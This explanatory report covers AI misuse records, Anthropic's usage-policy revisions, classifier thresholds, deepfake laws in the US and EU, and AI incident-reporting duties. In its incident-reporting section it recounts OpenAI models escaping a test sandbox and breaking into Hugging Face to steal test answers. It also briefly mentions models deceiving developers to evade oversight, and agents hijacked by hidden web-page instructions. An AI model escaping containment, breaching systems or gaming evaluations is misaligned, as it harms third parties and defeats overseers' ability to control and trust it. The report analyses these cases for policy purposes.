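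Anthropic added rules for machines because Claude can now control them. When Claude controls equipment that could hurt someone, and no person approves each action, a qualified person must be able to watch and stop the equipment. The equipment must also go into a safe state if the connection fails. Anthropic was anticipating harm with these rules, much as Brundage and colleagues did in 2018.

By contrast, Anthropic loosened its rule on automated publishing. The previous policy treated content that a customer generated automatically for publication as a high-risk use, which required human review and disclosure of AI. Rijo found that this use is no longer on the high-risk list. Anthropic still prohibits spam, disinformation and false authorship. But a company may fill a website it openly owns with accurate but dull machine-written articles that nobody has reviewed. Marchal and colleagues were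 worried about this kind of mass-produced content, so the policy has moved away from a concern raised in research on recorded misuse.

Recorded cases mostly added detail to bans that Anthropic already had: who builds the tool, where the data comes from, and what counts as operating a weapon. The earliest version of its rules, from 2023, predates the threat reports that Anthropic cites and already prohibited coordinated fake accounts, deceptive reviews, weapons, scams and the covert tracking of individuals. A few bans in the latest version are more specific than anything in the first. Anthropic now explicitly bans sexual images of people who did not consent, and tools for making them, where in 2023 it had only a general rule against pornography. That matches the finding by Marchal and colleagues that many of these images come from people who sell them, although Anthropic doesn't say that the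 study influenced it.

The revision also reflects the misuse Anthropic can observe directly. Anthropic added a section on influence operations, which were prominent in the September report, but gave little attention to the rules on scams. A developer of voice-cloning software that copied these priorities would prepare for influence operations when it should be preparing for scams.

### From a written rule to a closed account

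A developer can't enforce a usage rule until somebody can recognise a breach of it. For a rule against fake reviews, the developer first collects example requests and labels them. A request for 40 hotel reviews by 40 imaginary guests looks like a breach, while a request to correct the spelling in a real guest's review doesn't. The useful examples are borderline, such as a request from a web designer who wants 40 invented reviews to test a page layout. The people who label these examples need written instructions, and if they often disagree, the developer has to improve the rule before training any software.

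The exceptions listed in Anthropic's policy show what a category does not cover. For example, the company says that explaining how a medical condition works is general information, while interpreting one person's test results is a high-risk recommendation.

The developer can then use the examples when removing material from training data, training the model to refuse certain requests, or running a classifier that filters outputs while the model is in use. Klyman describes companies taking each of these measures. Any of them can be too restrictive. When Anthropic released Claude 3, it tested how often the model refused harmless requests as if they breached the policy.

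When misuse is rare, even an accurate classifier can flag mostly innocent conversations. If breaches occurred at the 0.002% rate Anthropic found for elections, a million conversations would include 20. A classifier that caught 90% of them and wrongly flagged only 0.1% of the other conversations would produce 18 correct flags and about 1,000 wrong ones. A company might accept that many mistakes when blocking replies, but it shouldn't when closing accounts.

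The company can do much better by looking at the whole account. Suppose each innocent user has 50 conversations and the classifier's errors are independent. The chance that a given innocent user gets at least one false flag is 1 − 0.999⁵⁰, or about 4.9%. The table shows what happens if the company requires more flags before it investigates.

| Flags required | Innocent accounts investigated, per million |
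|---|---|
| 1 | About 48,800 |
| 2 | About 1,190 |
| 3 | About 19 |

Someone who breaks the rule in ten conversations would almost certainly still be flagged at least three times. This is one reason OpenAI and Anthropic look for patterns in an account's activity.

This method is weak because it assumes that false alarms are independent of one another. A crime novelist, a propaganda researcher or a security tester may trigger the same false alarm every day for the same innocent reason. The method therefore protects specialists badly, although it protects ordinary users well. When a specialist is flagged, a person has to look at the context, and the specialist needs a way to explain it.

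Anthropic separates blocking from punishment for this reason. Its classifiers can stop a reply as the model produces it, but a block "does not by itself indicate a violation" of the policy. If the company suspects a violation, it may warn the user, slow down or limit their access, or suspend or close the account. It reports child sexual abuse material to the authorities.

The word "suspect" is new. The 2025 version let the company act if it learned of a violation, and Rijo considers the change important for every customer. It lets Anthropic act before an attack has finished, when waiting for certainty would take too long. It also means that an innocent company could lose a service it depends on because its work looked suspicious. The milder penalties help, since a warning does little harm to an innocent user and may prompt them to explain what they were doing. Appeals also help if the reviewer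 sees evidence the classifier didn't have. Decisions that a reviewer reverses are also very useful as new examples for the classifier, because they are cases it got wrong.

### Who is asking, why, and about what

Finding a weakness in a computer network takes much the same work whether the purpose is to fix the weakness or to break in. A classifier can't distinguish these purposes from the technical request alone, so Anthropic's rule depends on whether the system's owner has agreed to the work.

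| Who is asking | Rule |
|---|---|
| A company tests its own network | Permitted |
| An outsider tests it within the terms of a reward scheme for finding flaws | Permitted |
| An outsider tests it without permission, and means to report the flaw | Prohibited |
| A criminal tests it with a forged letter of permission | Prohibited, but it looks like permitted work |

The third row depends on permission rather than intent, which may seem harsh when the outsider means well. Permission leaves documents that can be checked, whereas intent is very difficult to check, and any intruder can claim to be helping. The fourth row shows the limit of relying on permission, which is why Anthropic also checks the person. Security professionals can apply to its Cyber Verification Program, and those who qualify get access with adjusted safeguards.

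Biology is more difficult because there is often no owner whose permission would settle the matter. The policy prohibits modifying a biological agent to "adjust or optimize" its virulence (how severe a disease it causes). Read literally, this would cover a scientist who weakens a virus to make a vaccine. The weapons section has no explicit exception for authorised work, unlike the computer security section. Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program can adjust what the classifiers block for a particular researcher. This solves the practical problem for approved scientists, but the written rule is still broader than the company can really intend.

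Intent was also disputed in the recorded cases. Vicens and Baptista (2026) reported in *Anthropic disrupts bioweapons research efforts, Russian hacking, Chinese Claude misuse* that Anthropic had broken up attempts to develop biological weapons. The company was more careful and didn't assert that the scientists meant harm. A developer can reasonably block work this dangerous without settling what the scientist wanted, but copying the headline into a catalogue would record a motive that nobody had established.

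Some categories of misuse need no distinctions between users or purposes. Anthropic prohibits sexual material involving children in all cases, including fiction, so this rule is simpler to apply than the one on hacking.

For surveillance, by contrast, the rule can depend entirely on the customer. Anthropic may sign contracts with governments that adapt its restrictions to their public mission and legal powers, if it thinks the remaining safeguards are adequate. Anthropic's *Exceptions to our Usage Policy* gives the example of allowing carefully selected agencies to analyze foreign intelligence, while keeping the bans on domestic surveillance, censorship, disinformation campaigns and weapons. An analyst at one of these agencies could make a request that would get another customer's account closed. Someone who reads only the public policy can't tell which limits apply to a particular agency.

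## How do laws and regulators use records of misuse?

A developer's usage policy binds only the people who use its products. Someone who sells fake nude pictures can switch to a developer with laxer rules, or to one that is also in the business of fake nudes. A law can apply to both the seller and the developer. Records of misuse can persuade lawmakers to pass such a law, and some laws now require AI companies to produce their own records.

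### One girl's story and the TAKE IT DOWN Act

In October 2023 a boy in Aledo, Texas, used AI to turn ordinary photographs of several girls at his school into nude images, and spread them on Snapchat. The family of one 14-year-old tried for almost nine months to get the pictures removed, and succeeded only after Senator Ted Cruz's office contacted Snapchat. Cruz introduced the TAKE IT DOWN Act in June 2024 and often told the girl's story in support of it. Congress passed it with only two votes against, and President Trump signed it on 19 May 2025.

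The US TAKE IT DOWN Act makes it a federal crime to knowingly publish an intimate image of an identifiable adult without consent, if the publisher means to cause harm or does cause it. It covers both real photographs and realistic AI fakes ("digital forgeries" in the Act). The maximum sentence is two years in prison, or three if the image shows a child. Since 19 May 2026, websites and apps that host user content have also had to remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request.

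Marchal and colleagues published their taxonomy, which included 22 tags for sexual images of adults, in the same month that Cruz introduced his bill. The Act has no findings section, so it cites no cases or statistics, and nothing in it reflects that study or any database. The public argument for it relied mostly on a few young victims. A senator can show that victims need a removal deadline by citing one family that waited nine months, and a count of similar cases would add little.

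A single case is much less useful for judging the harm a removal deadline could cause. Civil liberties groups warned that platforms given 48 hours to act on a request would delete lawful pictures rather than investigate. A catalogue of AI misuse wouldn't include those mistakes either, because wrongly removing a photograph isn't misuse of an AI system.

### Grok and the European ban

The European Union was already revising its AI Act when Grok began producing an estimated 6,700 sexualised images an hour. The European Commission had proposed a package of simplifications in November 2025, with no ban on such images. Parliament later added a ban on "nudifier" systems to its negotiating position, which it adopted by 569 votes to 45 (European Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence Act*). It approved the final text on 16 June 2026 by 423 votes to 57 (Digital Policy Alert, *European Parliament passed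 Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation*). Both votes were on the whole package, so neither measures support for the ban itself.

The resulting *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) adds two entries to the list of forbidden practices in Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act. One covers realistic images, video or audio that show an identifiable person's intimate parts or show the person in sexually explicit activity, without that person's explicit consent. The other covers child sexual abuse material. Both have applied since 2 December 2026.

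Under the ban, a company may not supply a system intended to make such material. It also may not supply a general system that foreseeably and repeatedly produces it without significant technical modification, unless reasonable safeguards reliably prevent this. The ban on intimate material does not cover cartoons, or virtual fitting rooms that expose no intimate parts.

The rule for users is narrower. It applies to "deployers" who use a system to make the forbidden material, and the AI Act's definition of a deployer excludes anyone acting in a personal, non-professional capacity. A boy who made naked pictures of his classmates for fun would therefore be subject to criminal law, not Article 5. The American Act would apply to him once he published them, but it doesn't prohibit selling him the app.

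Tech Policy Press' *EU Lawmakers Move to Ban AI Nudifiers But Enforcement Remains Unclear* explains that a company that breaks the EU ban on AI nudifiers risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover. Before the ban took effect, Lithuania's regulator told the outlet that the EU had not yet fully settled how national authorities and the European AI Office would divide the work. One day after it took effect, NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) reported that nine of the ten most popular nudification sites were still accessible in the EU. That is too soon to judge the law, and the Commission is still consulting on how to interpret it. Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026) reports that comments on the draft guidelines close on 8 January 2027.

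### What the European lawmakers relied on

The reasons for the new EU regulation are set out in its opening paragraphs, called recitals. These refer to the "widespread use" of systems that make intimate images without consent and to the "proliferation" of nudification apps, but cite no figure, incident, database or taxonomy. Michael McNamara, one of the two members who steered the text through Parliament, argued from the victims' experience, saying in the European Parliament's *AI Act* that the apps affect "real people, overwhelmingly women", and that their purpose is to humiliate and degrade.

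The recitals don't name Grok either, but the Grok scandal probably influenced the result. The Commission's proposal came before the scandal and had no ban, while the text adopted afterwards included one. The ban also covers general systems with poor safeguards, and so applies to a multipurpose chatbot like Grok. Lawmakers worried only about dedicated nudify apps could have limited the ban to systems intended for that purpose. An official could still have consulted AIID while drafting.

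The argument in the recitals depends on the scale of the misuse, which a database that counts events shows poorly. The estimate of Grok's hourly output is rough, but it conveys that scale better.

Records of misuse may matter more now that the ban applies. A company with a general system must have safeguards that take account of foreseeable misuse and must correct "observed or reported misuse". According to the recitals, regulators should also consider known misuse. A company could hardly call a trick for getting round its filters unforeseeable if an incident database or its own threat report had already described it. Careful companies will therefore have to read these records, but the rule may also make some of them more cautious about what they publish.

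### Who has to report an incident

Prosecutions produce records of misuse only when the police find a suspect. Reporting laws instead require AI companies to report misuse, and the table lists four of these duties.

| | EU AI Act, Article 55 | EU AI Act, Article 73 | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" | Providers of high-risk systems | Frontier developers | Frontier developers |
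| What they report | Serious incidents | Serious incidents | Critical safety incidents | Critical safety incidents |
| Who receives it | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | National authority; for some systems, the AI Office | Office of Emergency Services | Department of Financial Services |
| Deadline | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under a voluntary code | 2, 10 or 15 days | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
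| Must the report be public? | No | No | No | No |
| Applies from | August 2025 | August 2026 on paper, probably December 2027 in practice | January 2026 | 2027 |

Only large developers have to report under Article 55. The AI Act presumes systemic risk when a developer uses more than 10²⁵ calculations to train a model. California's threshold for a frontier model is 10²⁶. Most companies that make voice-cloning or face-swapping software use far fewer calculations than either threshold.

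The AI Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that "directly or indirectly" leads to one of four results, as DLA Piper (2025) sets out:

- death or serious harm to a person's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of duties under EU law that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

The law firm adds that many of the terms in this definition are vague or undefined, which has drawn criticism from industry.

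Providers can show that they comply with Article 55 by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. The code sets fixed deadlines for reporting serious incidents, which Article 55 requires "without undue delay". *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, from act legal, lists the deadlines: two days for a serious disruption of infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, property, fundamental rights or the environment. Providers then update the report every four weeks and file a final version within 60 days of resolving the incident.

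The final report must describe the inputs that led to the incident and any safeguards that failed or that someone bypassed. It must also include related patterns from the provider's monitoring, such as data on near misses. For a case of misuse, this would mean what the user typed, what the model answered and how often others had tried something similar. News reports almost never contain any of this. A first report can be incomplete, and filing one isn't an admission of guilt.

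Article 73 covers a different group, the providers of systems that the AI Act classes as high-risk because they are used for sensitive purposes such as hiring, credit scoring or policing. According to *EU AI Act Serious Incident Reporting*, a practical guide for companies, these providers report to the authority of the country where the incident happened. They have 15 days in most cases, ten after a death and two in the most severe categories. Under the 2026 regulation, a provider that developed both the system and the general-purpose model it runs on usually reports to the AI Office instead, which passes the information on.

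The AI Act's general start date was 2 August 2026, and the 2026 regulation doesn't list Article 73, the duty to report, among the provisions it postpones. But it postpones the rules that decide which systems are high-risk, to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Until those dates, the duty to report has little or nothing to apply to. Even afterwards, systems already on the market will mostly be exempt until their makers significantly change the design.

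The American laws set a much higher bar. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) explains that California, New York and Illinois define a "critical safety incident" identically. Three of the definition's four categories require actual harm: injury or death after someone steals or tampers with a model, injury or death after a developer loses control of one, and a catastrophe that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. The fourth covers a model that deceives its own developer to escape oversight, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

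California has required reports since the start of 2026. New York's law, which applies from 2027, gives companies less time, with a deadline of 72 hours. In *New York's AI Safety Reporting Law Sets Benchmark*, FoxxeLabs expects this deadline to put pressure on European regulators to ask for faster reports too.

Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) wrote in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* that, as of May 2026, only the EU, California and New York required reports of AI incidents. That seems to overlook China. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) names China and the EU as the two jurisdictions that had adopted incident reporting requirements for general-purpose AI by July 2025.

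### A deepfake scam and a break-in

To show how much these duties would cover, the table applies the current definitions to the fake video meeting that cost Arup about $25 million and the state-sponsored break-ins carried out with Claude. It treats each case as if it happened today in a place where the law applied. The results are one interpretation of the definitions, and a regulator could disagree.

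| Duty | Fake video meeting | Break-in run with Claude |
|---|---|---|
| EU, Article 55 | Probably not | Probably yes |
| EU, Article 73 | No | No, unless a high-risk system was involved |
| California and New York | No | No |

Article 55 is unlikely to require a report of the fake meeting, mainly because the duty falls only on providers of very large models. The $25 million loss may well count as serious harm to property. But if the fraudsters used a small face-swapping program, its maker would not have to report it. If they used a large model to write the script, its developer might have to, but only if it learned of the connection.

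The break-in is easier to bring under Article 55, because Anthropic makes a large model, knew about the attack and could see what the model had done. The code explicitly lists serious cybersecurity breaches, but the AI Act's definition of a serious incident does not. A spy who only copies files may cause no serious harm to property and no disruption, so a lawyer would have to argue that the theft infringed rights such as data protection. A company that had not signed the code could therefore more easily justify not reporting such a theft.

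California's law would cover neither case. It also wouldn't cover the scam in Taipei, which had more than 20,000 alleged victims, because the total of US$28 million is less than 3% of the law's $1 billion threshold. The law's deception category doesn't apply either, since it concerns a model that deceives its developer. In most recorded misuse, the user deceives the developer or the model, for instance by claiming to be a security tester.

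The images made with Grok are perhaps a stronger case for a European report than either example. They involved a large general-purpose model and plausibly infringed the rights of the people shown. Grok's developer, xAI, had signed the code's chapter on serious incidents. If xAI filed a report, neither the company nor the AI Office had to publish it.

### An incident that tested the rules

In July 2026, two of OpenAI's models escaped from a closed test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to steal the answers to the test. This is the most public case so far to test what the reporting laws require, although it wasn't misuse, because nobody had told the models to do it.

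Arnold and Llerena conclude that OpenAI arguably had no duty to report the event under the American state laws. The event caused no injuries and little financial damage, so only the category for deception could apply. It's unclear whether the models had deceived OpenAI or merely used every means available, and it's even harder to show that the event demonstrated a greater risk of catastrophe. They object that a company would need to investigate to learn whether it must report, although the purpose of a report is to start an investigation.

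In Europe, OpenAI did notify the AI Office, but specialists disagree about whether it had to. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, consider the event reportable but warn that later ones may not be. Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, doubts that the law required it. Both views are possible because the code mentions cybersecurity breaches and the AI Act doesn't.

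Lowering the reporting threshold would bring in more cases, but it could overwhelm regulators. Anthropic banned at least 832 accounts for malicious cyber activity in a year, and a separate report on each would flood an authority with accounts of beginners' failed experiments. Arnold and Llerena suggest lighter periodic reports, in which companies can combine similar events and leave out names, with urgent notices only for the most severe events. That would suit misuse particularly well, since regulators mostly need to know which methods are spreading.

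### Who gets to learn from the reports

The new records may never reach the people who build taxonomies. Mengesha and colleagues point out that reports under Articles 55 and 73 go to different parts of the EU system, and that nobody has a mandate to combine or publish them. California's emergency office will publish an anonymised, aggregated summary each year, with the first due in 2027. That summary could be nearly empty because so few companies report and the threshold for reporting is so high.

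Regulators have good reasons to keep misuse reports confidential. Publishing a full report on a break-in would show other attackers what worked, and publishing one on a sexual deepfake could expose the victim again. Companies will also disclose more to a regulator that keeps their reports confidential. But a regulator could publish the category of misuse, the type of harm and the safeguard that failed without revealing these sensitive details. Researchers could then compare its totals with those of the public databases.

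Even sharing between governments is limited. Arnold and Llerena criticise state laws that restrict what officials may share from companies' assessments of their own unreleased models, but note that the AI Act lets the EU share confidential information with other countries that sign an agreement.

European officials appear to be starting to use the information they receive. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the Commission has questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents. In November, the AI Office also presented a review of recent developments, including incidents, to an advisory forum.

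### Common definitions from the OECD and NIST

Authorities can combine their records only if they define "incident" the same way. The OECD has proposed a shared definition, which *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) quotes in full. It covers the "use" of AI as well as malfunctions, so it includes fraud committed with software that works properly. It also covers harm to communities and breaches of labour and intellectual property rights, none of which the AI Act's definition of a serious incident mentions. Copying an actor's voice for an advert without permission is therefore an incident under the OECD's definition, but possibly not a serious incident under EU law.

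In February 2025 the OECD added a common reporting framework, a form with 29 items, seven of them compulsory. They include what happened, who was harmed, how severely, and what the AI system was for. The framework isn't binding, and governments can adapt it to their own laws. Its main advantage is that two authorities with different thresholds could still compare the cases both had recorded.

Such a form would need more technical detail to cover misuse by AI agents. Ezell and colleagues want developers to keep logs of what an agent did, documents about how it works and information on the tools it used, and to give them to investigators on request. They observe that public databases rarely contain such material because it is sensitive. Without it, an investigator may be unable to tell whether an agent stole a file because its user asked for it, which would make the user the culprit, or because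 a hidden instruction on a web page hijacked the agent.

In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a profile of generative AI in July 2024 as a companion to its voluntary guidelines on managing AI risk. It lists 12 risks, several of which include misuse:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- violent or hateful content
- threats to the integrity of information, such as disinformation
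- threats to computer security
- obscene or abusive content, including sexual images made without consent

Other risks on the list, such as invented facts and environmental damage, do not involve misuse. Fraud has no category of its own, so fraud using a cloned voice would have to go under information integrity.

The profile was never binding. President Biden requested it in an executive order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. That July, the Trump administration's AI Action Plan told NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from the main guidelines. Companies can still use the profile's 12 risks as a checklist, but the category closest to deepfakes and propaganda lost political support within a year of the profile's publication.

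### Incidents labelled by European risk level

The MIT AI Risk Repository has tried to connect the public databases directly to the law. Its software assigns each AIID incident one of the AI Act's risk levels, placing 5% in the prohibited class and 26% in the high-risk class. These figures don't measure how much of the recorded harm the AI Act addresses.

The AI Act assigns risk levels to systems and practices, not incidents, so the levels are a poor guide to how bad an incident was. A program that clones voices for audiobooks doesn't become high-risk when a fraudster uses it to impersonate someone's daughter. The system used in the Arup fraud would probably get a low label, even though the company lost $25 million. A hiring program that wrongly rejects one applicant could be labelled high-risk, although far less money is at stake.

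The labels also don't show that anyone broke the law or had to report anything. Many of the incidents happened outside the EU or before the relevant rules applied. A nudify app from 2023 broke no rule in Article 5 of the EU AI Act at the time but would probably break one now, so the share of incidents labelled prohibited depends on which version of the Article 5 list the software applies. A provider would have to report an incident labelled high-risk only if it also met the definition of a serious incident.

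The figures have also changed, and the reason is unclear. An earlier version of the MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker* classed 3% of about 1,200 incidents as prohibited and 35%, or about 425, as high-risk. AIID's numbering had reached only 1828 by mid-November 2026, so 26% is at most about 475 incidents. If the old labels had stayed the same, at most about 50 of the 600 or so newer incidents, or 8%, could be high-risk. That is possible, because many newer entries are deepfake scams, but a change in how the software applies the categories would explain the drop just as well.

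The labels are still useful for finding cases, for example when a regulator wants every incident that might involve a prohibited practice and has lawyers to read them. A wrong label then adds only a few minutes of reading, but nobody would notice the error in a headline percentage.

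## How well do the rules match the misuse on record?

*AI Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024)* (2024), which appeared in the same month as the taxonomy by Marchal and colleagues, compared the policies of nine AI developers and found that only Stability AI's specifically covered non-consensual nudity. Stability AI makes image models, and companies that make only language models have less reason to mention such images. Every company also prohibited harassment, which would cover many of these images. Still, the policies rarely named a form of abuse that was easy to find in the news.

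Klyman's survey covered only companies, but for AIR 2024, researchers went line by line through 16 company policies and eight government policies from the European Union, the United States and China. They sorted the risks they found into 314 categories. Governments named fewer categories than companies did, and the binding parts of the EU's AI Act covered only seven of the taxonomy's 45 mid-level groups. No company's policy mentioned harm to workers' rights, although President Biden's executive order on AI did. Much of this is now out of date because both governments and companies have changed their rules.

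AIR 2024 compares rules with each other and contains no incidents, so it can't show whether a prohibition matches anything people do. *AIR-Bench 2024* (2024), a set of safety tests for AI models, uses the same categories and has the same limit. A model could do well on those tests and still help with a kind of misuse that no policy had mentioned.

### Three studies that use incidents

Three other studies do use recorded incidents, but all of them cover AI harm in general, and misuse makes up only part of each.

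In *The AI Model Risk Catalog*, Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues (2025) compared the risks developers warn about with the incidents recorded in the AI Incident Database. They collected about 460,000 model cards from the model-sharing site Hugging Face and found 37,401 mentions of risks. Malicious use made up 4% of these mentions but 22% of the incidents. Academic lists of AI risks came closer, at 17%.

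The gap between 4% and 22% is probably real, but the comparison may exaggerate it. Most models on Hugging Face work with language, while much of the recorded misuse involves fake images and voices. Developers also copy one another's model cards, and 96% of the risk sections were exact duplicates, so a single popular warning can be counted thousands of times.

*Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* covers 1,331 incidents that harmed children or could have harmed them. Its coders listed misuse or abuse as the main failure in 297 (22%). A larger group, 398 incidents, involved systems that broke the norms of their setting. For example, Snap's chatbot discussed unsuitable topics with accounts registered to 13-year-olds.

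The researchers argue that a companion chatbot can pass a test that checks each reply separately and still make a child dependent on it over several weeks. That is plausible, but they didn't run any benchmark tests, despite the paper's title, and the incident counts don't show that any of the systems had passed such a test.

Sexualisation and sexual exploitation account for 447 of the child incidents, but the coders recorded malicious use as the main failure in only 100 of them. The researchers conclude that measures against misuse would miss most of these cases. That conclusion may be too pessimistic, because the coders could record only one main failure per incident. If a pupil used a nudify app to humiliate a classmate, the coder had to choose between the pupil's malice and the app maker's negligence. The coders also agreed only moderately on failure modes (0.67 on a measure similar to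 Cohen's kappa), and the distinction between improper and malicious use was one of those they found hardest.

Allmendinger and colleagues compared 1,901 incidents with the warnings to investors in companies' filings with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), and found no matching warning for half of the incidents. Companies registered with the SEC must describe any risk that a reasonable investor would consider important.

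Disclosure varied widely by type of misuse. Companies never disclosed the relevant risk for 42% of incidents involving fraud, scams and manipulation, or for 62 of the 64 involving disinformation, surveillance and influence. Cyberattacks and weapons were among the types they disclosed most often. The researchers attribute this to companies including a harm in their filings when it could cost them money. If fraudsters use a deepfake to advertise a fake investment on Facebook, the victims lose their savings, but American law largely shields Meta from liability for what other people post.

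A company can ban disinformation in its usage policy without mentioning it to shareholders, so a missing warning to investors does not show that a ban is missing. The study also leaves out most of the incidents the researchers collected, because 6,771 of the 9,001 involved no company registered with the SEC. OpenAI, which was not registered, was linked to more incidents than any registered company except Alphabet.

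### Recorded harm that no rule forbids

None of these studies directly tests the rules by checking each recorded case of misuse against the prohibitions in force where and when it happened, so nobody can reliably say what percentage of recorded misuse was allowed.

Some rules clearly leave out misuse that is on record. Anthropic's policy allows a company to publish poor machine-written articles on its own website, and the TAKE IT DOWN Act doesn't cover the sale of nudify apps.

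These two gaps need different responses. A law against selling nudify apps restricts very little that anyone would want to defend, but a ban on dull articles would require someone to decide which articles are dull. Search engines can more easily handle that problem by ranking those pages lower. A recorded harm is a good reason to consider a rule, but the rule may do more damage than the harm.

### Forbidden uses with few recorded cases

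The opposite mismatch is easiest to see among image models. In *Monet*, Wang, Xu and Lin (2026) listed every use prohibited or restricted by at least one of seven websites that host such models. They then searched those sites and an archive for models openly advertised for these uses. By the end of May 2026 they had found 23,947, counting different versions and copies separately.

| Prohibited or restricted use | Models advertised for it |
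|---|---|
| Sex and nudity | about 18,100 |
| Infringement of intellectual property | 9,065 |
| Violence, gore and horror | about 940 |
| Likenesses of real people | 935 |
| Spam and deception | 58 |
| Political misinformation | 20 |
| Self-harm and dangerous behaviour | 18 |
| False health information | 4 |
| Hate, harassment and extremism | 1 |

A model can appear in several rows. Wang and colleagues used GPT-5 to classify the models, and it was right about 90% of the time in a sample that people checked. The counts in the smallest rows could therefore easily be off by a few models.

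All seven sites restrict hateful material, but the search found only one model made for it. This doesn't show whether the rule is needed or whether it works. People may be able to make hateful pictures with an ordinary model. The same is probably true of political fakes, which were common in the collection by Marchal and colleagues although only 20 models specialise in them. Makers of hateful models may also avoid advertising them, and the search relied on what they advertised.

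The largest row needs just as much caution, because a regulator could not tell from its total of 23,947 how much was abuse. Much of the sexual material shows invented adults. Some sites restrict such material, but it harms no identifiable person. The row also includes 1,105 models that place minors in sexual contexts, which is far more serious.

### Models that their makers cannot take back

Most of the usage rules described so far depend on the developer being able to close a user's account. Anyone can download an open model and run it on their own computer. The licence may forbid sexual deepfakes, but the developer can't see what people make and has no account to close. *Video Deepfake Abuse* calls such terms effectively unenforceable.

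Its comparison of ten popular open video models supports this. Stable Video Diffusion's licence has two sections against intimate images made without consent, but the model still accounted for 46% of the search results for the ten models in three sexual forums on Reddit, compared with 24% in three ordinary forums. Mochi 1's licence doesn't mention such images, and that model had 0.2% of the results in the sexual forums. The results cover sexual content in general, so they are a rough measure of abuse, but people evidently didn't choose a model based on its licence terms.

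*Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, May 2025) found almost 35,000 downloadable models adapted to produce images of particular people, mostly on Civitai. Users had downloaded them almost 15 million times. In a detailed sample of 2,000 models, 96% targeted women. Across the whole collection, the targets ranged from global celebrities to Instagram users with fewer than 10,000 followers. Many models had descriptions or tags that suggested sexual use, which the hosting sites prohibited.

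Civitai banned models of real people that same month. A year later, Wang and colleagues found only 935 such models on eight sites. The low count is not clear evidence that the ban worked, because the two studies searched very differently. Hawkins and colleagues collected everything that carried Civitai's own "Celebrity" tag, while Wang and colleagues used a short list of keywords. Users had also copied more than 5,000 of the banned models to Hugging Face, according to *Video Deepfake Abuse*. Some stayed there for nearly five months despite requests to remove them.

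Wang and colleagues saw a similar move after Civitai tightened its general content rules on 23 April 2025. The next day, a large number of restricted models from Civitai appeared on an archive site that publishes no content rules. The number of new restricted models on Civitai itself barely fell, from 451 in April to 446 in May. About 12% of the models in the study were still available through the archive after their original host banned them. This figure doesn't show how often bans fail, because the study could not include models that had disappeared everywhere.

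A developer has more influence before it releases a model. Stability AI filtered sexual images out of the training data for the second generation of its Stable Diffusion models, but apparently not for the generations before and after. *Video Deepfake Abuse* counted the adapted versions on Civitai that carried a sexual label:

| Generation | Sexual versions | Sexual versions for each non-sexual one |
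|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1 | 37,075 | 0.49 |
| Stable Diffusion 2 (filtered) | 186 | 0.20 |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 19,015 | 0.69 |

The filtered generation was much less popular for every purpose, so the last column is a fairer comparison than the raw counts. It still favours filtering, but by a smaller margin. Anyone who disliked the filtered generation could keep using the old one, so the table doesn't show that people made fewer sexual images overall. Filtering would probably achieve more if every developer of a capable model did it.

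Keeping a model on the company's own computers does not guarantee that it won't be misused, as the Grok scandal showed. But a company can change a hosted model for every user at once, whereas Stability AI cannot remove the first Stable Diffusion models from people's hard drives.

### Did a new law reduce misuse or move it?

In *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) tested this with two events from spring 2025. On 28 April the House of Representatives passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which made it almost certain to become law. A week later MrDeepfakes, one of the largest sites for sexual deepfakes, closed after losing a service provider. The researchers counted weekly posts from November 2024 to September 2025 on the message board 4chan and two other sites, which they left unnamed to avoid sending them visitors.

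To estimate what would have happened without the two events, the researchers combined other pornographic sections of the same site into a mixture for each section with deepfakes. Each mixture, called a synthetic control, had closely followed its deepfake section before the vote, so they used it to forecast the following weeks. They repeated the calculation for the other sections, which the events should not have affected, to see whether the deepfake section stood out.

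| Section | Weekly posts compared with the forecast | Rank of the change |
|---|---|---|
| 4chan, adult requests | +3,294 | 1st of 10 |
| Website A, deepfakes | +737 | 1st of 27 |
| Website B, "AI-generated" | +103 | 1st of 51 |
| Website B, "Fakes" | +17 | 23rd of 43 |
| Website B, "Celebrities" | −65 | 8th of 48 |

The increase on 4chan was large, but the 4chan section ranking first of ten is only weak evidence, because a section would rank first by chance one time in ten. The material there was certainly relevant, since 86% of a sample of 1,000 opening posts asked for a sexual deepfake, often of a girlfriend, wife, colleague or classmate. The results for Website B are harder to interpret because its "AI-generated" section may mostly show invented people, and there was no clear change in the two sections more likely to show real people.

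Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro conclude that the law and the closure mainly moved activity to other sites, but the size of the increase suggests that something else contributed too. MrDeepfakes had about 49,000 posts over roughly seven years, or about 130 a week. Even if all its users had moved to Website A, that rate would explain less than a fifth of the 737 extra posts there, unless MrDeepfakes had become much busier before it closed.

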